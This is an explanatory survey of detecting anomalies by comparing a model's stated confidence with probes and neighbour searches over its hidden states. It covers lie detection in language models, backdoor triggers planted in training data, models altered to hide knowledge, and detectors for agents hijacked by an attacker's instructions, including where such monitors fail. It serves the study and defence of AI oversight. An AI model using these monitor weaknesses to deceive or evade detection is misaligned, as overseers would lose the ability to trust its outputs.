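# Comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal evidence to detect anomalies

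## What is compared and how a mismatch is scored

A neural network indicates its confidence in an answer through the probabilities it computes for the possible answers or through a number it writes out. Its inner layers also carry information about the answer, which researchers can read in several ways. This information often agrees with the indicated confidence, but a mismatch may be a sign of something abnormal, such as a lie, a response that someone planted during training, or an input unlike the training data.

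*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model is asked "Is Sting a police officer?" The model assigns a high probability to "yes", while a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers gives a higher probability to "no", the correct answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" 95% and the classifier gives it 10%. The model could be hiding something, but the classifier could also be wrong, and some models are about 95% confident on almost every question, whether or not they answer correctly. To use the gap as evidence, one has to know how large it is on ordinary questions.

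### Hidden states and stated confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called hidden states, or activations. An output layer uses the final layer's vector to compute one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An image classifier ends the same way, with a probability for each class of object.

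Outputs and hidden states therefore don't provide independent evidence, because the model computes its outputs from its hidden states. A classifier trained on the last layer uses the same vector that the output layer converts into probabilities. If the classifier and the output disagree, either the output layer discards or gives different weight to information that the classifier uses, or the classifier is wrong.

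Stated confidence is how sure the model is according to its output. The most common form is the token probability, which the output layer gives to an answer or a class. Verbalised confidence is a figure the model writes, such as "90%". A less familiar form is the self-report logit, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline for lie detection. The model receives a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and the log-probability of "Yes" (denying a lie) is subtracted from that of "No" (admitting one). If the model puts 80% on "Yes" and 20% on "No", the result is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. A positive result would mean that the model gives the admission a higher probability than the denial.

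These forms can disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalised figures with token probabilities for 30 models on eight classification tasks and found that, on average, the two were only weakly associated across items. The title uses "internal confidence" to mean token probability, which could be confusing because a token probability is an output. Comparing it with a written "90%" uses no evidence from the hidden states beyond what the output already contains.

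### Reading the hidden states

Researchers usually measure internal evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model itself is left unchanged. They run the model on questions with known answers, store the hidden states, and fit the probe to predict a label such as true or false. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden-state vector by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Other probes combine several hidden states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) pools the hidden states of a whole passage before classifying them, and the largest probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues is a small transformer that combines hidden states across both tokens and layers.

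A nearest-neighbour method needs no fitted weights. It stores the hidden states of labelled examples and finds those closest to the hidden state of a new input. If nine of the ten closest carry the label "no", the internal evidence favours "no". The stored examples can also show whether the new input is unfamiliar. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested several scores, including the local outlier factor, which compares the density of stored examples around the new point with the density around its neighbours.

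One can also summarise the trusted examples by their mean and spread. The Mahalanobis distance of a vector x from the trusted mean μ is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies across the trusted data and how the components vary together. For a single number, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If trusted values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. The vector can be a raw hidden state or something computed from hidden states. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) combines the outputs of probes at every layer into one vector and measures its distance from the trusted mean.

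Directions in the space of hidden states can be used to rank answer options. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. For each question, Dingeto subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. Right options tend to lie further along this direction than wrong ones, so the options of a new question can be ranked by their position on it.

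A detector can compare the model's answer with a probe's output, a vote among neighbours or a position along such a direction, because each is evidence for a particular answer. A distance only measures how unusual a hidden state is, so the detector has to combine it with stated confidence in another way, for instance by flagging outputs that have both high confidence and a large distance.

### A score for the gap

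Probabilities are awkward to subtract, because the step from 98% to 99.9% is a much larger change in the odds than the step from 50% to 52%. Log-odds avoid the problem. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Let s be the stated confidence in the answer the model gave and p the probability that the probe gives to the same answer. A simple disagreement score is then

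score = ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

In the opening case, the score is 2.94 − (−2.20), or 5.14. If the probe had been undecided, at 50%, the score would still have been 2.94. A high score can therefore mean that the internal evidence contradicts the output, or only that it doesn't support so much confidence. Liu and colleagues give these two situations separate names.

The score can be large at extreme probabilities even when the model and the probe favour the same answer. If the model puts "yes" at 99.9% and the probe puts it at 85%, the score is 6.91 − 1.73, or about 5.17, slightly above the opening case. Capping the stated confidence at 95% lowers the score to 1.21, but also discards any real difference between 95% and 99.9%.

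Habitual overconfidence causes more trouble than the extremes do. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that verbalised confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same items. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, answered 15.7% of the items correctly, with a calibration error of 0.497 for its token probabilities and 0.783 for its verbalised confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three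 to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

For such a model the raw score is high on nearly everything, lies and honest answers alike. The remedy is to measure the average gap on a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and subtract it. Say a model states 95% every time and the gap on trusted questions averages 2.10, which is what a probe reading of about 70% produces:

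| Stated confidence | Probe | Raw score | Score minus usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.75 | −1.35 |
| 95% | 70% | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 50% | 2.94 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 10% | 5.14 | 3.04 |

The undecided probe now hardly stands out, but the contrary one still does. The stated confidence is the same in all four cases in the table, so the probe alone would rank them in the same order. When a model's stated confidence is always near its maximum, comparing it with a probe reveals little more than the probe does alone. Subtracting the usual gap doesn't change the order of cases within one model. It can only suggest a sensible threshold or put models with different usual gaps on the same scale.

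### What counts as abnormal

A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a different internal process from the one that produces a model's outputs on trusted inputs. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that one can often check an output against the true label, but has no comparable way to check whether the process behind it was normal. The concept of a mechanistic anomaly comes from the Alignment Research Center, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states that a model may process an ordinary input abnormally and a strange one normally.

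A wrong answer is not in itself an anomaly. Models often get things wrong by their normal process, because the training data lacked the fact or repeated a common misconception. One of ARC's examples is a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model could write the same words because it lacks the answer or because it is portraying a character who would lie.

An anomaly can also occur without a mismatch. Johnston and colleagues worked with models trained to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. On many questions, the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer. A disagreement score that relies on a truth probe is unlikely to flag these cases, because the output and the internal evidence both point to the true answer. A detector that measures how unusual the hidden states are does not depend on such a disagreement.

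The score is also not a good way to find ordinary mistakes. Suppose the probe gives 10% to two answers, and the model states 95% confidence in one and 55% in the other. If stated confidence is informative at all, the 55% answer is more likely to be wrong, yet it scores 2.40 while the 95% answer scores 5.14. Adding the two log-odds makes more sense for catching errors than subtracting them. Subtraction suits a detector that looks for confidence the internal evidence does not account for.

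### Measuring a detector

A detector assigns each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of anomalies it flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags by mistake. Suppose two anomalous outputs score 5.1 and 2.9, and three normal ones score 3.5, 1.0 and 0.2. A threshold of 3 catches one of the two anomalies and wrongly flags one of the three normal cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two groups, here 50% and 67%, which gives 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports this measure for lie detectors.

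AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The five scores above give six pairings of an anomalous case with a normal one, and the anomalous case scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. One detector that Johnston and colleagues tested reached 0.964 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct answer differ and 0.926 where they coincide, so right answers from the wrong process were nearly as easy to detect as wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Sarfati and colleagues note, so a badly calibrated signal can still separate the cases well.

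### Detectors that compare and detectors that do not

Work on lie detection often speaks of a gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. Only some detectors measure that gap.

Dingeto's detector scores each option of a multiple-choice question along the direction described earlier, then subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. If the highest score is 3.0 and the model picked an option that scored 0.5, the result is 2.5. The result is zero if the model picked the top option, and it doesn't depend on how sure the model was of its choice. For free-form answers, Dingeto builds the list of options from the model's own samples. This difference then separated hidden knowledge from ignorance poorly because some candidate always stood out, so Dingeto switched to using the top score alone, which doesn't depend on which answer the model gave.

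Hollinsworth and colleagues train probes on labelled examples to return a high score when a reply contains a falsehood. The probes read only the model's internals, and their scores are never compared with the model's stated confidence. The "contrast score" doesn't use stated confidence either. It is the difference between two probe scores, one computed after the researchers write "Yes." as the model's reply to a follow-up question and the other after they write "No." Subtracting one from the other cancels any bias the context adds to both.

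Detectors that read only outputs include the self-report logit and the log-probability classifier that Cooney and colleagues run alongside their probes. The classifier uses the probabilities of yes-or-no replies to follow-up questions. Detectors are commonly sorted by the access they need, which does not show whether they compare internal evidence with the output. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated content, separates white-box methods, which use hidden states, from methods that need only text or generation probabilities. A plain probe and a detector that compares a probe with the output both count as white-box.

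Comparing stated confidence with internal evidence is worthwhile only if it detects more than either does alone. Either could be the harder one to beat. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that plain output confidence outperformed activation probes at spotting false answers in six of seven models above 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157 AUROC. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found the reverse on FinQA, a set of questions about financial documents, where a probe outperformed the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 in three model families.

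How often a model is wrong while confident may be part of the explanation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) subtracted the AUROC of each model's confidence from the AUROC of a probe, using only the half of the questions on which the model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the models got 39% of these questions wrong, and the probe's median lead was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how it was fitted. Where the models got only 17% to 26% of these questions wrong, the probe added little.

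Even a clear gain from using both signals does not show that the mismatch between them helped, because two imperfect detectors that make different mistakes usually do better together, whether or not their disagreement means anything. For example, on a model altered to hide its knowledge in some domains, Dingeto's detector reached an AUROC of 0.848, a set of behavioural cues from the outputs reached 0.860, and the two together reached 0.899.

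### Rare events

The rarer the anomalies are, the better a detector has to be. Suppose one in 10,000 runs of a model is deceptive, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A million runs contain 100 deceptive ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 runs, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It equals πR/(πR + (1 − π)F), where π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 47.6% at a base rate of 1%, although the detector and its AUROC are unchanged. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect on detectors that look for AI agents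 taken over by an attacker's instructions. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

If one episode in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be real. This is the best argument for adding a second signal. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and an episode counts as an alarm only when both flag it. If their mistakes were independent, a million episodes would produce 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. If they made the same mistakes, the second detector would change nothing. Stated confidence and a probe's output both derive from the same hidden states, so their mistakes are unlikely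 to be fully independent, and the overlap has to be measured for each model and each kind of anomaly.

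## Nearest neighbours against the softmax in image classifiers

Hidden states are easy to compare with the output in an image classifier, because every training image has a class label. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used those labels to check a network's answer with a nearest-neighbour search at every layer. The classifiers were small and the results are now dated, but later neighbour methods follow much the same steps.

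### Counting the neighbours that disagree

For a new image x, the search returns the k closest training images at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75. For a candidate class j, the method counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up the counts over all layers:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (neighbours whose label is not j).

This sum, the nonconformity, means little on its own, because ordinary images also have neighbours from several classes, especially in the early layers. The method therefore computes it for a calibration set, labelled images that took no part in training, using each image's true class. These images serve as the trusted set. The method then works out how many of them fit their own class as badly as x fits class j:

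p_j(x) = (calibration images with a sum of at least α(x, j)) / (all calibration images).

This fraction is an empirical p-value, and the general technique is called conformal prediction. The method predicts the class with the largest p-value and reports two more numbers:

credibility = the largest p_j(x)

"confidence" = 1 − the second-largest p_j(x).

Suppose a network gives a softmax probability of 0.97 to "3". The method looks at three layers with five neighbours each. One neighbour disagrees with "3" at the last layer, three at the middle layer and all five at the first, so the sum is 9. Only 2 of 100 calibration images have a sum that high. If five of the nine dissenting neighbours are labelled "8" and four "5", the result could look like this:

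| Class | Neighbours with this label | Nonconformity | Calibration images that reach it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 of 100 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 1 of 100 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 0 of 100 | 0.00 |

The credibility is 0.02, but the method's "confidence" is 0.99, because the second-best label fits even worse than "3" does. Papernot and McDaniel found high "confidence" on most inputs and based their evaluation on credibility.

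If all nine dissenting neighbours were labelled "8", the nonconformity of "8" would be only 6. If 20 of the 100 calibration images had a nonconformity of at least 6, the method would answer "8" with a credibility of 0.20. Credibility therefore measures the support for the best-supported class, which may not be the class the network chose. To score a mismatch, one would use the p-value of the network's own answer, which is still 0.02. Neither credibility nor this p-value uses the softmax probability, so the method replaces the stated confidence rather than comparing it with the evidence from the neighbours.

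### Unfamiliar and altered images

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). Predicting from the neighbours' labels instead of the network's output hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

They then gave the two digit classifiers images unlike their training data. Some came from other datasets, and others were the usual test images rotated by 45 degrees.

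| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Papernot and McDaniel summarise these results as a credibility below 10% for the nearest-neighbour method, against 20% to 50% for the network, but the figure below 10% is true only of MNIST.

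Comparing the averages also makes credibility look better than it should, because the two scores are on different scales. The softmax probability is nearly always above 0.8 on ordinary test images, so a fall to 0.33 is a clear warning too. Credibility varies much more on ordinary images. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST, and credibility averaged 0.66 on ordinary digits. A lower average on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't show that credibility separates them from ordinary ones any better than the softmax does.

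The p-value gives a rough false-positive rate in advance. If new images come from the same source as the calibration set, about a tenth will have a p-value of 0.1 or less for their true class, so a credibility threshold of 0.1 should reject at most about a tenth of them. Sitawarin and Wagner found that this threshold cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. A lower threshold rejects fewer ordinary images, but the size of the calibration set limits how low it can be. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 images for MNIST, so the smallest p-value above zero is 1/750, or 0.13%. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, most alarms would be false even at that false-positive rate.

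Papernot and McDaniel also intended the method for adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. They created these with three standard attacks. The table gives the network's accuracy first and the neighbours' accuracy second.

| Images | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
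| SVHN | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner column is good evidence that hidden states can indicate the correct class when the network's output is wrong. In the early layers, the altered image still has neighbours from its original class, and its representation moves towards the wrong class only in later layers. The basic iterative attack leaves far fewer neighbours from the original class, so predictions based on the neighbours are mostly wrong too. Even then, credibility was below 0.5 for most of the altered traffic signs, while the softmax probability of the wrong class was often above 0.9.

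Later work found inputs that defeat the neighbour check. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless concluded that credibility detects adversarial examples more robustly than a softmax score.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, reduced the comparison to one ratio:

trust score = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

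A filter first removes a share of the training examples in the sparsest regions, because these examples may be outliers. The distance to a class is then the distance to its nearest remaining example. Suppose the nearest "8" is at distance 2, the nearest "3" is at distance 4, and all other classes are further away. A prediction of "3" then scores 2/4, or 0.5, and a prediction of "8" scores 4/2, or 2. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

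Like Dingeto's difference between option scores, the trust score uses the classifier's answer but ignores how confident the classifier was. An image classified as a "3" with 51% confidence gets the same trust score as one classified as a "3" with 99% confidence if the two lie in the same place.

Jiang and colleagues tested neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions on five small benchmark datasets. They ranked the test examples by each score and measured how often the classifier was right among the highest-ranked examples and wrong among the lowest-ranked. The trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence throughout. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which measures how clearly the neighbours favour one class but not whether the classifier chose that class. Comparing the neighbours' evidence with the classifier's output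 therefore seems to help, although the filter may account for part of the gain. The distances in these tests were between raw inputs, so the evidence came from the training data and involved no hidden states.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a guarantee, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed. With enough data, a high trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. The score therefore can't identify mistakes that the Bayes-optimal classifier would also make. For example, if a blurred image has a 60% probability of being a "3" and a 40% probability of being an "8", the best possible answer is "3", which is wrong 40% of the time.

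The bound on the filter's error also suggests why images would be harder. One term in the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2D), where n is the number of examples and D the number of dimensions. Halving that term takes 2^(2D) times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for D = 5 and about a trillion for D = 20. Fewer examples are needed if the data lie close to a surface with few dimensions, because the dimension of the surface then replaces D.

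The advantage of nearest neighbours over the softmax mostly disappeared on images. Jiang and colleagues computed distances in the last layers of networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found little or no improvement over the softmax. They call the outcome on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, "essentially a negative result". The networks' high accuracy may be part of the reason, since the trust score's lead on a simpler digit dataset narrowed as they trained the network to higher accuracy. It can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 network got almost 30% of its test images wrong.

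*ShiftGuard* (2026) similarly found that combining softmax confidence with a simpler distance, that of an image from the centre of its class, didn't improve error detection. The network had fitted its training data almost perfectly, and the images it was confident about mostly lay close to a class centre. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so distance did add separate information, but this may have been mostly noise. Combining the scores hurt error detection most among confident predictions, where the softmax values are so close together that a little noise reorders them. *ShiftGuard* didn't test the trust score or nearest neighbours, which might have done better.

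### What neighbours depend on

Which examples count as an input's nearest neighbours depends first on how distance is measured. For an input at (1, 1), an "8" at (1, 0) is much closer than a "3" at (10, 10) by straight-line distance. Cosine distance, which Papernot and McDaniel used, compares only the directions of the vectors, so it makes the "3" a perfect match. Neither measure is correct in general, and an input's neighbours can appear to support the network's answer under one and contradict it under the other.

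Comparing the softmax with the nearest neighbours also depends on correct labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images that had high credibility, based on their neighbours, in a class other than their official label. They found several with wrong or doubtful labels, such as a "4" labelled as a "9", so a mismatch can reveal a bad label. Bad labels in the training data can also hide a fault. If someone has planted training images with a trigger and a false label, a new image with the trigger may have those images as its neighbours, and they would support the false label. Searching only trusted examples avoids this.

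The choice of layer matters because the last layers nearly repeat the output, while the first layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors gives all layers equal weight, so its total combines both kinds of evidence. Topological evolution dynamics, a later backdoor detector, tracks how the ranking of neighbours changes from layer to layer.

Even a good set of neighbours doesn't show why a network gave its answer. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a large image network had classified as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players, seven of them black, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the answer changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed white tennis players on grass. The first set of neighbours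 gave reason to suspect that the ball mattered, but testing this required cropping the image.

### Neighbours in language models

Text classifiers also have fixed classes, so the method carries over to them easily. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) adjusts a classifier's confidence with a neighbour score. In one test, a model trained on film reviews classified Yelp reviews. When the score used only the distance to the neighbours, it averaged 0.49 on correct answers and 0.41 on wrong ones. When it also used whether the neighbours' labels matched the prediction, the averages were 0.50 and 0.27. The adjusted confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on wrong answers, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 on correct ones. In this test, checking whether the neighbours' labels disagreed with the prediction separated wrong answers from correct ones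 much better than measuring unfamiliarity alone.

Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, applied conformal prediction to the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa, two older families of language models that they had trained to classify text. Their nonconformity score is the average distance to the nearest examples of the candidate class, divided by the average distance to the nearest examples of other classes, which is roughly the inverse of the trust score. They took the hidden states from a single layer, and in the smaller models an intermediate layer often worked best. The gains over softmax-based scores were mostly small. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.7% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, and stayed at 86.1% on a larger test of the same kind. They chose the layer and the number of neighbours separately for each dataset, which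 may explain some of the improvement.

The results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are more informative. The smallest model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", yet credibility on these questions averaged 0.576, not far below the 0.645 on the "true" ones. The model represented the two kinds of question so similarly that the neighbours supported the same wrong answers as the output, so comparing them could detect little.

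Generative models have no fixed list of classes. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) grouped factual questions by the model's answer and averaged the hidden states in each group to get a centre for that answer. At a layer between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, the hidden state abruptly moves close to the centre for the answer the model is about to give. When the model answers wrongly, the centre for the right answer is sometimes also among the nearest. This trace of the right answer was more informative than the model's confidence in its reply, but only about as informative as the right answer's rank in the final output. Someone who can see all the output probabilities may therefore learn little more from the hidden states.

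*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of a model's written reasoning from those at the end, and averages the differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. It classifies a new solution as correct if that solution's difference is closer to the average for correct solutions. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it caught 87.4% of the wrong solutions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and wrongly flagged 27.1% of the correct ones. It caught only 51.3% of the wrong solutions by a model with four billion parameters.

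The method can also choose among a model's attempts at a problem. A majority vote over 64 solutions by the smaller model answered 56.7% of the problems correctly, and a vote among the 16 solutions closest to the "correct" average raised this to 70.0%, a gain of four problems in a competition with only 30. Overall, *CLUE*, which uses internal evidence, matched or outperformed methods that rank solutions by token probabilities, a form of stated confidence. Neither approach uses the gap between the two.

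Two other recent papers each keep only one half of the original method. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) looks up how a model did on similar past questions and combines that record with existing uncertainty scores, but it measures similarity between texts and needs no hidden states. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) keeps the conformal calibration but not the neighbours. Its score combines evidence from the layers with how often the model repeats an answer across samples.

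Probes have become the main way to read truth from hidden states, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) offer a reason in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They compared paired examples with and without fabricated content in three models of about seven billion parameters. The difference was mostly a shift of the average hidden state in one direction, and detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs clearly beat it. A probe can learn to ignore the thousands of other directions, while a plain nearest-neighbour search includes them all in its distances.

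## Distribution shift: features against class scores

A classifier can be very confident about an image of something absent from its training data. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that confidently labels a crab as "clapping", although its training images contained nothing like a crab. Such a difference between the training data and the inputs a model receives in use is called distribution shift.

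The softmax function is partly responsible for high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because it divides all the probability among the known classes. A probability of 99% therefore means only that one class scored far higher than the others, which can also happen for an image that belongs to none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

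Part of the hidden state also has no effect on the output. Researchers usually call the last hidden state of an image classifier its features. For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called the class score or logit. Suppose there are three features and every class gives the third one a weight of zero. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 50) then get identical scores, even if the third feature never went above 1 in training. Real networks have many directions in feature space along which a change affects no class score. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, there are at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. An input can be extreme in all of them without lowering the network's confidence, so a detector that reads the features has evidence that the output lacks.

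### A score for "none of these"

Wang and colleagues turned this evidence into an extra class score. Their method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), works on a trained network and needs no examples of unfamiliar images. Unlike nearest-neighbour credibility, it uses the network's class scores as well as its hidden states.

The method starts with the features of a sample of training images (200,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiments). It moves the origin of the feature space so that the class scores need no constant term. It then stacks the feature vectors into a matrix X, one row per image, and computes the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the main subspace, which contains the directions in which the training features extend furthest. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones.

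A new feature vector has a part inside the main subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The residual, r, is the length of the perpendicular part. If the training features all lay close to a floor, the residual would be the new vector's height above the floor.

Residuals and class scores are on different scales, so the method multiplies the residual by a constant:

α = (average top class score on training images) / (average residual on training images).

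The product v = αr is the virtual score, which joins the real class scores l₁ to l_C in the softmax. The ViM score is the probability of the added class:

ViM = eᵛ / (e^l₁ + … + e^l_C + eᵛ).

Suppose the training images have an average top score of 10 and an average residual of 0.5, so α is 20. The table shows the result for four new images, ignoring all class scores but the highest.

| Top class score | Residual | Virtual score | ViM |
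|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.12 |

Against a top class score of 12, a virtual score of 4 gives a ViM score near 0, while one of 14 gives 0.88. α is set so that an average training image has a virtual score equal to its top class score, and so a ViM score of about 0.5. A ViM score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that the image has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar. The threshold has to come from ordinary images, and is usually set to accept 95% of them.

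The log-odds of the ViM score show how it combines the two signals:

ln(ViM / (1 − ViM)) = v − ln(e^l₁ + … + e^l_C).

ViM subtracts a measure of output confidence from a virtual score, which is internal evidence that the input is unfamiliar. When one class dominates, the confidence measure is close to the top class score. It therefore depends on the size of the class scores, whereas the softmax probability depends only on the differences between them. In a two-class network, scores of 12 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 4 and −6. With a virtual score of 8, however, ViM is 0.02 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

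ViM falls as stated confidence rises, whereas the disagreement score defined at the start rises with it, so ViM does not test for a mismatch even though its formula is a subtraction. The last two rows of the table have the same residual, but the higher class score in the last row lowers the ViM score from 0.88 to 0.12. ViM combines two warning signs, unusual features and low class scores, and is highest when both are present. This is reasonable if unfamiliar images tend to get lower class scores, but an unfamiliar image with a high class score, like the crab, needs an especially large residual to be flagged.

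### ViM against its two halves

Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from four sets. OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs that people checked one by one, Texture has close-ups of surfaces, and iNaturalist has plants and animals. ImageNet-O contains images that an earlier network had confidently put in the wrong class. These are the AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network:

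| Method | What it reads | OpenImage-O | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Output | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.571 | 0.773 |
| Log-sum of class scores | Output | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.785 |
| KL matching | Output | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.657 | 0.836 |
| Residual | Features | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.866 |
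| ViM | Both | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 | 0.909 |

The ViM score combines two terms, the residual and the log-sum, and it did better than either alone on every set, which is good evidence that the combination helped this network. The features did best on textures, and the output did better on species, where the differences from known classes are small. KL matching, which compares all the class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class, outperformed ViM on iNaturalist. Those images had the smallest residuals of the four sets, so the features had less to contribute.

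ImageNet-O comes closest to testing confident mistakes, since its images were chosen because a network was confident about them. As expected, the softmax probability was only slightly better than chance on these images. The residual alone reached 0.816, and adding the class scores raised this by only 0.023.

The advantage was also much smaller on other networks. ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but its lead over the next-best method was 0.043 on BiT, between 0.009 and 0.017 on three others, and 0.002 on the remaining two. On one of those two, a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of images, the log-sum alone reached 0.949 and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.960.

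A second measure is the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones. Many papers call this the false-positive rate, because they count an accepted image as a positive. ViM's average miss rate on BiT was 41.5%, against 53.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 77.8% for the softmax probability. On DeiT, another transformer, ViM did worse than the softmax probability, with a miss rate of 70.0% against 66.4%.

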